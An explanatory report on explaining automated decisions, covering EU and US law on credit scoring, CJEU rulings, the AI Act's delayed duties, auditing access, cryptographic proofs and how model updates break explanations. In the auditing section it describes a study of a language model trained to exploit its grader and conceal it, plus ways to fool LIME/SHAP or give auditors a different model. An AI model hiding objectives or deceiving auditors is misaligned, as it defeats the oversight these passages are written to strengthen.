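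### What an explanation gives away

EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights can easily meet this definition, and explanations can reveal them. If a model adds up 20 weighted inputs, anyone who can obtain 21 well-chosen scores can work out the whole formula. An explanation that lists the weights reveals nearly all of it at once. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proves that an attacker who receives gradients as explanations can similarly rebuild a simple neural network with few queries. Copying is therefore a real reason to limit disclosure, though a stronger one when the recipient is a rival who can send thousands of queries than when it is an applicant who asks once.

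Explanations can also expose other people's data, as when a lender explains a refusal by showing the most similar past customers. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that some feature attributions help an attacker guess whether a particular person was in the training data.

The security argument for withholding details is strongest where people try to evade the system. A thief who knows which transfers a bank's fraud detector flags will make different ones. The argument is weaker in lending, because an applicant who pays off debts to improve a score has usually become more likely to repay a loan.

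All of these are reasons against publishing everything. They count for much less against a judge or an inspector who is bound to secrecy.

### The right to meaningful information

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them in certain cases, such as when the person consents or a contract makes them necessary. The person can then demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

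The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of a preamble that is not binding by itself. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) therefore argued that firms had to describe their systems in general but did not have to give reasons for a particular decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide who makes the decision. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weightings secret, arguing that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* recounts, the Court held in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision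 if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither firm might have had to give her a useful explanation, because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at a score. The ruling did not settle how much SCHUFA had to disclose.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

That answer came in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian case that the Court had suspended until it decided SCHUFA. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her by automated means as not creditworthy. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

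An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company owed her more. The company supplied nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declared itself satisfied. When CK challenged this, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
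- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court pointed out that without such a list, a company could give false information.

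The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula on its own, or a detailed description of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. A complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining it. For profiling like CK's, the national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

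That last suggestion is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It might have shown CK that she would have got the phone contract at another address. Moving house to get the contract would have been unrealistic, but she could have challenged the company for judging her by her neighbours.

The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful. The ruling is less helpful about how CK could check this. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be complete enough for her to verify that the decision rested on it. The CJEU replied that she can check her personal data under another part of Article 15 and that the company must explain why its actual profiling differed from the result it had sent her, but it did not order the company to give her the means to test that explanation.

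### Who weighs a claim of secrecy

The company had also invoked a trade secret. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception. A company that believes the information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

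The company therefore cannot decide for itself what to keep secret. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so they could receive the list of other customers' scores even if CK never saw it. In trade secret disputes, EU law already allows a court to restrict documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

This arrangement comes close to what principle 8 of the Asilomar list called for, since a human authority can examine the explanation, but that authority may not be competent to do so. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to work out what to ask for. Enforcing the right can also take too long to help someone who needs a phone. CK had been waiting for an answer since before October 2019, and enforcement took more than five years.

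None of this helps the turbine's owner, because the network's inputs describe a bearing and the GDPR protects only people.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers machines as well as people's data, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, exams, credit scoring and policing, and systems that are safety components of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Four articles deal directly with explaining a decision. The table gives their dates as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

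| Article | Who must do what | Main recipient | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation before the system goes on sale, and keeps it up to date | Authorities and assessors | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging | Deployers and authorities | The same dates |
| 13 | The provider supplies instructions for use | Deployers | The same dates |
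| 86 | The deployer explains a decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III uses only |

The technical documentation is the fullest of these accounts. It covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The public does not see it. Market surveillance authorities can also demand the source code, but only if both they need it to judge whether the system complies and tests and documents have proved insufficient.

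Article 12 is much less detailed. It requires that the system be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation, but it lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. For all other systems, somebody must still choose the fields, and Nian and colleagues proved that a missing field can make it impossible to tell whether a system complied with a rule.

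*Article 13*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must state the accuracy users can expect and the circumstances that could reduce it, and, where relevant, describe how to collect and read the logs. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable", so a provider of a black box could presumably comply by stating that the system has none. The 2026 amendments moved machinery largely into its own legislation. If Article 13 did cover the turbine, the power station would get the error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and a guide to the log, but not necessarily a reason for any particular stop.

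The general public gets the least information. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it has a use listed in Annex III, must enter the system in a public database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European digital rights groups, welcomes the survival of the register but objects that providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sell the system. The amending regulation justifies the shorter entry as more proportionate. Providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can request it. That protects people only if an authority requests it, and published reasons would have helped outsiders tell authorities which exemptions to check.

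### When the right in Article 86 begins

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it also covers decisions in which a human took part, if they were based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions that people make with a machine's help. It excludes critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

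The amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, apart from one paragraph on guidelines. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms is unchanged. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise explains that whatever the regulation did not defer applies from that day. The widely used unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives this date on its *Article 86* page, and the later dates for Article 13.

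Article 86 already applies, but two other provisions may leave it with little to apply to. One is Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk and is in the postponed sections. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The person affected could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

The other provision, Article 111(2), is harder to get around. It exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption is from "this Regulation", not just the postponed sections, and deployers count as operators. Read literally, it would exempt a bank from Article 86 for as long as the bank uses an unaltered credit model bought in 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030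 even if their design has not changed.

A court might reject both arguments, since they would leave Article 86 with almost no effect for its first 16 months. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs has prepared for requests with its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which advises businesses on how to answer them. Until the courts decide, a person who can use the GDPR is safer relying on it.

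### Was the delay justified?

The Annex III duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for regulated products a year later, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. The official justification is that the tools for compliance were late. European standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into requirements engineers can test. Firms that follow a standard are presumed to comply with the duties it covers once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to the Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the standards committee had still not published the AI Act standards in July 2026. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In the amending regulation, the EU argues that the added costs of keeping the old date would have outweighed the benefits.

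EDRi replies that the EU could have issued guidance and funded the authorities instead of reopening the law. It also thinks the delay rewards providers for rushing, because those that sell a system before the new deadline may avoid the high-risk duties. Meanwhile, people at work, at school or in contact with the police go without the promised safeguards. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are largely cosmetic, and that the EU has only gained time.

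The official case is reasonable for duties that nobody can meet confidently without a standard, such as showing that a system is transparent enough. It is weaker for record-keeping, because a provider can write down where its training data came from without a European standard. If it fails to do so in 2026, it may be unable to work this out in 2028. The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. The final text sets fixed dates, so late standards at least cannot delay the duties automatically.

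### Specific reasons in American credit law

US lenders have for decades had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The notice must contain the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not an acceptable reason. The duty applies regardless of how much of the decision was automated.

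The reasons a lender gives an applicant can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short or explaining why that matters. But it must name the factors that actually affected the decision, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan.

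The commentary also describes two ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The invented figures below show that the two methods can pick different reasons.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
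|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| Credit history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |

One method gives income as the main reason and the other gives credit history, and the commentary accepts both. Lenders are therefore free to choose the reference cases, and the same freedom made Shapley values ambiguous. American law allows this as long as the reasons are specific and relate to factors the lender actually scored.

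The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and said that lenders must be able to validate them. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest item on its sample form. If an algorithm cut someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason.

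The CFPB can withdraw guidance of this kind quickly, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Lenders would gain little from the withdrawal of any circular, however, because the Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons, and an applicant can sue to enforce that requirement.

CK would have fared better in one respect under a rule like the American one, because the notice of refusal would have had to give her the main reasons or tell her how to get them. The European right is stronger in another respect, because it requires an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company applied. A notice that read "address" would hardly provide that, though it would satisfy an American regulator.

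### What each level of access reveals

An applicant needs an explanation to contest one decision, but an auditor has to find out whether the explanations can be trusted. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do when a company lets them send queries, look inside the model, or read the surrounding documents. For the turbine, the differences might be these.

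| Access | What an auditor can do | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Check counterfactuals, recalculate Shapley values, test known types of fault | A quirk that nobody thought of testing |
| Some internal values, such as gradients | Search faster for small changes in the readings that flip the decision | How the network combines the readings |
| Full internal access | Trace and suppress parts of the network, scramble its weights to test the charts, retrain a copy | Why the developers made it this way |
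| Documents, code and training data | Find missing bearing types, unapproved changes and poor tests | Behaviour that the developers never recorded |

Documents are a different kind of evidence rather than a higher level of access to the model, and an auditor can have them without being able to run the network. Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can mislead. The auditor sees only the cases somebody chose to try, and a clean result may mean that the search was poor. With internal access, the auditor can use the gradients to steer the search towards failures, or retrain a copy slightly to see whether an unwanted ability was suppressed rather than removed.

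In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams with different levels of access to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data discovered the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Because only one team had such limited access, the result could be due to chance, and it does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more. Still, research on explanations has few experiments like this, in which researchers plant a fault for others to find.

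Companies object that deep access puts their most valuable property at risk. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors work at the company's offices, or through an interface that runs any test they choose without letting them copy the weights. The turbine's supplier could easily do this by inviting the certifier to spend a week at its office with a locked-down computer.

An auditor with only query access also cannot tell, however many queries they send, whether the model answering is the one customers get. A supplier intent on cheating, as Volkswagen was, could connect the auditor to a better model.

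### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Cryptography offers a partial solution. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights:

C = H(W ‖ r)

H is a hash function like the one that protects the turbine's log. W is the network's weights, and r is a long random number that stops anyone from checking a guess at the weights against C. C reveals nothing useful about W, but the supplier cannot later find different weights that produce the same C.

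When the turbine stops, the supplier sends the score, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short file that convinces the recipient that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The statement would be:

there exist W and r such that H(W ‖ r) = C, f_W(x) = y and E(f_W, x, s) = e

Here x is the readings, y is the score that the network f produces from them with weights W, and e is the explanation. E is the agreed explanation procedure, and s is the random numbers it uses. If the supplier used one network to calculate the score and another to calculate the explanation, it could not produce a valid proof, except with negligible probability.

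Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *ExpProof*, which uses LIME as the explanation procedure. They took up the argument of Bordt and colleagues that explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. Proving that LIME was run correctly is awkward because it takes random samples and then searches for the best-fitting simple model. A firm that could choose the random numbers might draw samples until it got a convenient explanation, so the proof has to cover the sampling too. For the search, *ExpProof* proves that the final answer is close enough to the best possible one, which takes much less computation than proving every step.

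On small neural networks and standard tables of data about people, including credit records, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and about 0.12 seconds to check, and the file was about 13 kilobytes. A turbine that stops a few times a year would need only a few minutes of computing a year. At 1.5 minutes per proof, a lender that refused 10,000 applicants a day would need 250 hours of computing a day, or about 11 machines like the one used in the tests running continuously, which a large bank could afford.

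Proofs take far longer for larger models. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. LIME needs many runs, so proving one explanation based on 300 altered copies of the input could take up to 75 hours with the same method and no shortcuts.

One of CK's difficulties was that the company sent her an account that did not match the profiling used against her. A valid proof tied to a published commitment would have exposed the mismatch without revealing the formula, but she would also have needed the operator to show which commitment its score came from.

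Even a mathematically perfect proof shows only that the supplier ran LIME correctly, and LIME can itself be misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a model that discriminates by race on real cases but not on the artificial ones that these methods generate. A firm could commit to such a model and produce a valid proof for every misleading explanation. The proof also can't detect a loose sensor, because it takes the readings as given. And if the supplier alone chooses the explanation procedure, it can pick the one that suits it.

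The technique therefore works best alongside an inspection. A certifier could examine the network once at the supplier's office, test it for tricks of this kind, and sign the commitment. The power station could then check each explanation against the signed commitment without seeing the weights. The signature covers only the weights the certifier examined, so the supplier would need a new signature each time it retrained the network.

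## Can an account survive updates to the model?

A signed commitment fixes which weights the certifier examined, but the supplier may replace those weights within a year, perhaps because it has recordings of more bearing failures or because the turbines now run hotter. Suppose version 3.2 of the network produced the score of 0.80 when both readings were high, and the supplier now delivers version 3.3. An engineer runs both versions on the same four combinations of readings.

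| Vibration | Temperature | Version 3.2 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High | Normal | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Normal | High | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| High | High | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both versions stop the turbine when both readings are high. But the Shapley shares, which divide the rise in the score between the readings, change from 0.45 to 0.50 for vibration and from 0.25 to 0.10 for temperature. The counterfactual changes too. If the temperature had been normal, version 3.2 would have given a score of 0.40 and left the turbine running, while version 3.3 would have given 0.55 and still stopped it.

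Suppose the crew learned that a normal temperature would have prevented the stop, and spent a month improving the cooling. That explanation is still true of version 3.2, but the turbine now runs on version 3.3, which stops it for vibration alone. An auditor who tested the old explanation on the new version could wrongly conclude that somebody had misled the crew. Every explanation therefore needs a version number, just like every log entry.

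### How often retraining breaks a counterfactual

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, trained models on three datasets, found counterfactuals for them, and then trained replacement models on changed data. One dataset had corrections to coding errors, another covered loans from a range of years, and the third came from two schools. When the models were neural networks, only 47% to 52% of ordinary counterfactuals still worked on the replacement. With logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, the figures were 54%, 31% and 29%.

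An update can invalidate counterfactuals even when it changes few decisions. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained 20 small networks on four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each. Retraining on a random resample of the same data changed 4.9% of predictions, more than any other kind of alteration they tried. Yet across all the alterations, only 52% to 68% of ordinary counterfactuals remained valid, depending on the dataset. This is probably because a search for the smallest change that reverses a decision stops just past the threshold, where a slight shift in the model's scores can undo the reversal.

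Feature attributions may survive updates better. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) retrained a fraud detector as later transactions came in. He then replaced the five inputs that an old explanation ranked highest with typical values, and measured how far the new detector's score moved. The score moved 72% to 77% as far as when he replaced the top five from a fresh explanation, and at least 13 times as far as when he replaced five random inputs. The gap between old and fresh explanations did not grow over the four periods he tested. These results are encouraging, but they come from one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method.

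### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Retraining can change individual decisions without making a model any better or worse. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 models for each combination of medical image type and network design. The 50 differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer, and their accuracies almost never differed by a statistically significant amount. Yet the share of images on which they did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

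If even one of the 50 models differs from the rest, that counts as disagreement, so these figures overstate how many diagnoses would change if one model replaced another. But nobody could give a medical reason for a diagnosis that did change, because the models differed only by chance. Lending has the same problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that an applicant may question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

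Two models can also reach the same decision by relying on different inputs. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 networks and compared which inputs mattered most when two networks gave the same answer. On tabular data, changing the random starting weights generally reduced the overlap between those inputs more than changing the order of the training data. A supplier that wants stable explanations might therefore retrain from the same starting weights, although the experiment did not test retraining on new data.

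Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and sending an expert the cases where their outputs differ. If three of five retrained networks would stop the turbine and two would not, the crew at least learns that the decision was close.

### Explanations with a safety margin

Upadhyay and colleagues look for counterfactuals that would work on the current model and also on slightly different ones:

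argmin over x″ of max over δ in Δ of [ ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ · c(x, x″) ]

Here x is the real input and x″ is the altered one. Δ is the set of plausible shifts in the model, and M_δ is the model after shift δ. The term ℓ grows as the shifted model's output for x″ gets further from 1, the desired outcome. The term c measures the effort needed to change x to x″, and λ sets how much weight that effort gets. The program repeatedly finds the shift that makes ℓ largest, then adjusts x″ to withstand it.

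A simplified version for the turbine would assume that the next update could raise any score by up to 0.15. With version 3.2, a normal temperature gives a score of 0.40, which could rise to 0.55, so the method would reject that counterfactual. A normal vibration reading gives 0.20, which could rise only to 0.35, so the method would report vibration, although that change is twice as large (8 median deviations against 4). Version 3.3 gives 0.15 for normal vibration, so this explanation would have survived the update.

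The results for neural networks show a similar trade-off. Cost here is the total size of the changes to the inputs, so it can be compared only within a row.

| Data | Ordinary: still worked | Robust: still worked | Ordinary: cost | Robust: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants, corrected records | 47% | 72% | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| Californian business loans, different years | 52% | 97% | 3.78 | 4.90 |
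| Portuguese students, different schools | 48% | 97% | 10.09 | 21.05 |

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves a trade-off between the size of the change a counterfactual requires and its chance of failing after an update. How much more change robustness requires varies with the method and the data. The results shown here are some of Kostrzewa and Zięba's, averaged over eight kinds of model change, with distance measured as the average change per input, in median deviations. On the German data, 22% of the robust counterfactuals failed even on the original model.

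| Method | How it chooses | Survived, home credit | Distance, home credit | Survived, breast tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | Smallest change that works now | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | Closest real case with the desired outcome | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| APΔS | Must survive small random changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
| BetaRCE | Must survive on most of 32 retrained models | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
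| RobX, balanced | Moves towards cases where scores are stable | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher standard of stability | 100.0% | 1.37 | 100.0% |

APΔS seems to offer a good trade-off on the credit data, but it fails on the tumour data because its guarantee covers only small changes to the weights. There, 94% of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights. A buyer told that an explanation is "robust" should ask what kind of update the supplier tested. Even the best figures may overstate survival under real updates, because the altered models all learned from essentially the same data.

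Robust counterfactuals also put the burden on the person who has to act on them. An applicant earning £30,000 might have to reach £50,000 rather than £45,000. A lender could instead promise to honour the £45,000 figure for a year and assess returning applicants with the old model. The lender would then bear the risk that the old model was too generous and would have to keep it running. For a dispute about a past decision, the ordinary counterfactual is still the better explanation, because it gives the smallest change that would have changed the decision.

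### Auditing the update itself

Hemmat and Fatemi (2025), in *Delta-Audit*, propose subtracting the old version's feature attributions from the new version's:

Δφ(x) = φ_B(x) − φ_A(x)

With Shapley values, the turbine's vibration share rises by 0.05 and its temperature share falls by 0.15, which together account for the fall in the score from 0.80 to 0.70. Hemmat and Fatemi use a simpler attribution, the drop in the score when one input returns to a baseline value. By that measure, vibration falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and temperature from 0.40 to 0.15. Temperature matters less than before under both methods, but vibration matters more under Shapley values and less under the simpler method. The changes under the simpler method also add up to −0.30, although the score fell by only 0.10. Hemmat and Fatemi treat such a mismatch as a warning that one-input-at-a-time attributions may be unreliable.

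A test of the method covered 45 pairs of models. In five pairs, the models differed only cosmetically, such as in how they searched for the same neighbours, and their ten most important inputs were identical. Changes to how a model learns produced much larger differences. The method needs little enough computation to run before every release, and it would have alerted the turbine manufacturer to the change in the role of temperature.

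*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes scoring explanation methods by how little their results change from one version of a model to the next. This score is useful when the model has barely changed. But a method that gave temperature a share of 0.25 in both version 3.2 and version 3.3 would score well despite being wrong.

Manufacturers may have to check routinely whether an explanation still holds after a model is updated. For *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research and conducted 36 interviews, mainly about industrial uses of AI. They found that most explanation methods focus on helping data scientists evaluate a model, and that using these methods at other stages is underexplored or unpopular with practitioners.

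### Replaying an old decision

If someone disputes the stop after the update, the surest check is to rerun version 3.2 on the original readings. Training involves chance, but *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that choosing a particular trained model fixes each individual's score. An exact replay still needs more than the weights.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
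|---|---|
| The exact model file | Version 3.3 gives 0.70, so the logged 0.80 looks false |
| The raw readings and the code that prepares them | The network receives different numbers |
| Settings, including the threshold and any random seeds | A score of 0.53 means "stop" at 0.5 but not at 0.6 |
| The software libraries and type of processor | A rounding difference moves a score across the threshold |
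| Any documents the system retrieved | A language model answers from a newer manual |
| The explanation program and its reference cases | Nobody can reproduce the Shapley shares |

Data preparation is easy to overlook. Many networks receive standardised readings, which engineers calculate by subtracting the training data's average and dividing by its standard deviation. With an average of 61 °C and a standard deviation of 10 °C, a reading of 81 °C becomes 2.0. If the supplier retrains on a hotter year with an average of 66 °C and the same standard deviation, that reading becomes 1.5. An auditor who combined the old weights with the new preparation code would therefore give version 3.2 the input for a bearing at 76 °C.

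The turbine's network retrieves no documents, but a language model that writes reports for the crew might consult the maintenance manual. The log should then contain the passages the model retrieved, because a link to the manual may later lead to a different edition.

An auditor needs the saved weights of version 3.2 to repeat one of its decisions, and retraining the network from scratch is a poor substitute. Apicella and colleagues advise anyone who wants to reproduce a training run to record separately the random states behind the starting weights, the order of the data, and any random switching-off of units during training. They also advise recording the software, hardware and settings that make calculations repeatable, but warn that results may still differ between machines. These records help to explain how the network came to behave as it did. The manufacturer should test the archive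 by replaying a sample of logged stops before it switches versions, while engineers can still compare the results with the running system.

### Models that change out of sight

Replay depends on the supplier if the network runs on the supplier's servers and the turbine only sends readings and receives scores. The supplier could change the network without renaming it, or withdraw it. The manufacturer can detect many changes by sending the same test readings every day. If high vibration with a normal temperature has always returned 0.40 and now returns 0.55, somebody has changed the system. The test set should include many cases near the threshold, where a small change is most likely to reverse a decision. A language model that chooses its words partly at random needs repeated tests, because one different answer proves little.

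Detecting a change does not restore access to the old version. The log would still show that the network returned 0.80, but without the old version nobody could check what it would have returned at a normal temperature. The manufacturer should therefore compute any explanation it may need while the version is still available, and ask in the contract for notice of changes and continued access to old versions.

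A system that keeps learning in use raises the same problem with every adjustment, because the version that made a decision may exist for only a few minutes. The simplest solution is to have the system learn in batches and save each version before it is used. Hourly copies of a network with 10,000 weights, at about 40 kilobytes each, would take up only 350 megabytes a year. Hourly copies of a language model with 13 billion weights would take up roughly 230 terabytes a year, so its operator would have to update it less often or save only the differences between versions.

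### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some updates approved before making them. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* says these "predetermined change control plans" replace separate authorisations for each significant change. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024, and a version titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is dated August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance also explains which changes still require a new application.

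The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

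Neither set of rules would normally cover the turbine, but suppose both did, and the manufacturer had planned to retrain the network every year on new recordings from the same type of bearing. It would release a new version only if that version caught at least 58 of 60 recorded failures and caused no more than one false stop in a recorded year of healthy running.

| Change | Under an FDA-style plan | Under the AI Act's test |
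|---|---|---|
| Planned retraining that passes both tests | No new application | Not a substantial modification |
| Planned retraining that fails a test | The plan does not permit release | The planned change does not cover it, so the provider must assess its effect on compliance |
| Retraining that nobody planned | New application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Substantial if it affects compliance |
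| Using the score to predict gearbox failures as well | New application | Substantial if nobody planned it, because the purpose changes |

Version 3.3 could pass both accuracy tests, and its new reasons for stopping might then go unnoticed under either set of rules. The manufacturer could close this gap by adding a condition to its plan, such as requiring engineers to review any update that moves an input's share by more than 0.10 on agreed reference cases. Temperature's share fell by 0.15, so version 3.3 would need a review. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer would also have to correct any instructions that told crews a normal temperature would prevent such a stop.

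The main difference is who judges the plan. The FDA reviews it before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems carry out the initial assessment themselves and are also the first to decide whether a later change is substantial. They have an obvious interest in deciding that it isn't. The FDA's approach offers a stronger outside check, but a manufacturer can get approval only for changes it can describe in advance. The AI Act's test is more flexible for unplanned changes, which makes good records of each update more important.

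### A new theory for each version

Müller and colleagues propose maintaining a theory made of readable rules that match every recorded decision. This approach assumes that the black box stays fixed. They recommend starting a new theory if the supplier replaces the network, and leave more efficient ways of handling changing models to future work.

The manufacturer can still use the old recorded readings, because they show which conditions occur in practice, but it has to run them through the new network to get new decisions and LIME scores. For a record as large as the one in the abalone trial, with 4,177 observations and 5,000 altered copies of each, that means almost 21 million runs. A small network could manage this easily, but it could be expensive if a supplier charges for each score.

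Rebuilding the theory could also make the update easier to audit. For example, the old rules might let the turbine run with high vibration if the temperature is normal, while the new ones would stop it. An engineer comparing the two sets would see that difference without calculating Shapley values. The manufacturer would still need the old theory and a working copy of version 3.2 to answer questions about the stops that version caused.

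## What must be kept when a system is shut down?

Those questions can still arise after the turbine has been scrapped. An insurer may reopen an old claim, or a court may take years to hear one.

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) reports that the program treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. In 2021, when the program was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

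That inquiry left a good public record, but Amazon left almost none when it dropped an experimental hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". No independent auditor examined the tool, and Amazon published no review of what had gone wrong. Frimpong therefore concedes that any claim about a lasting effect on Amazon's recruiters is a guess.

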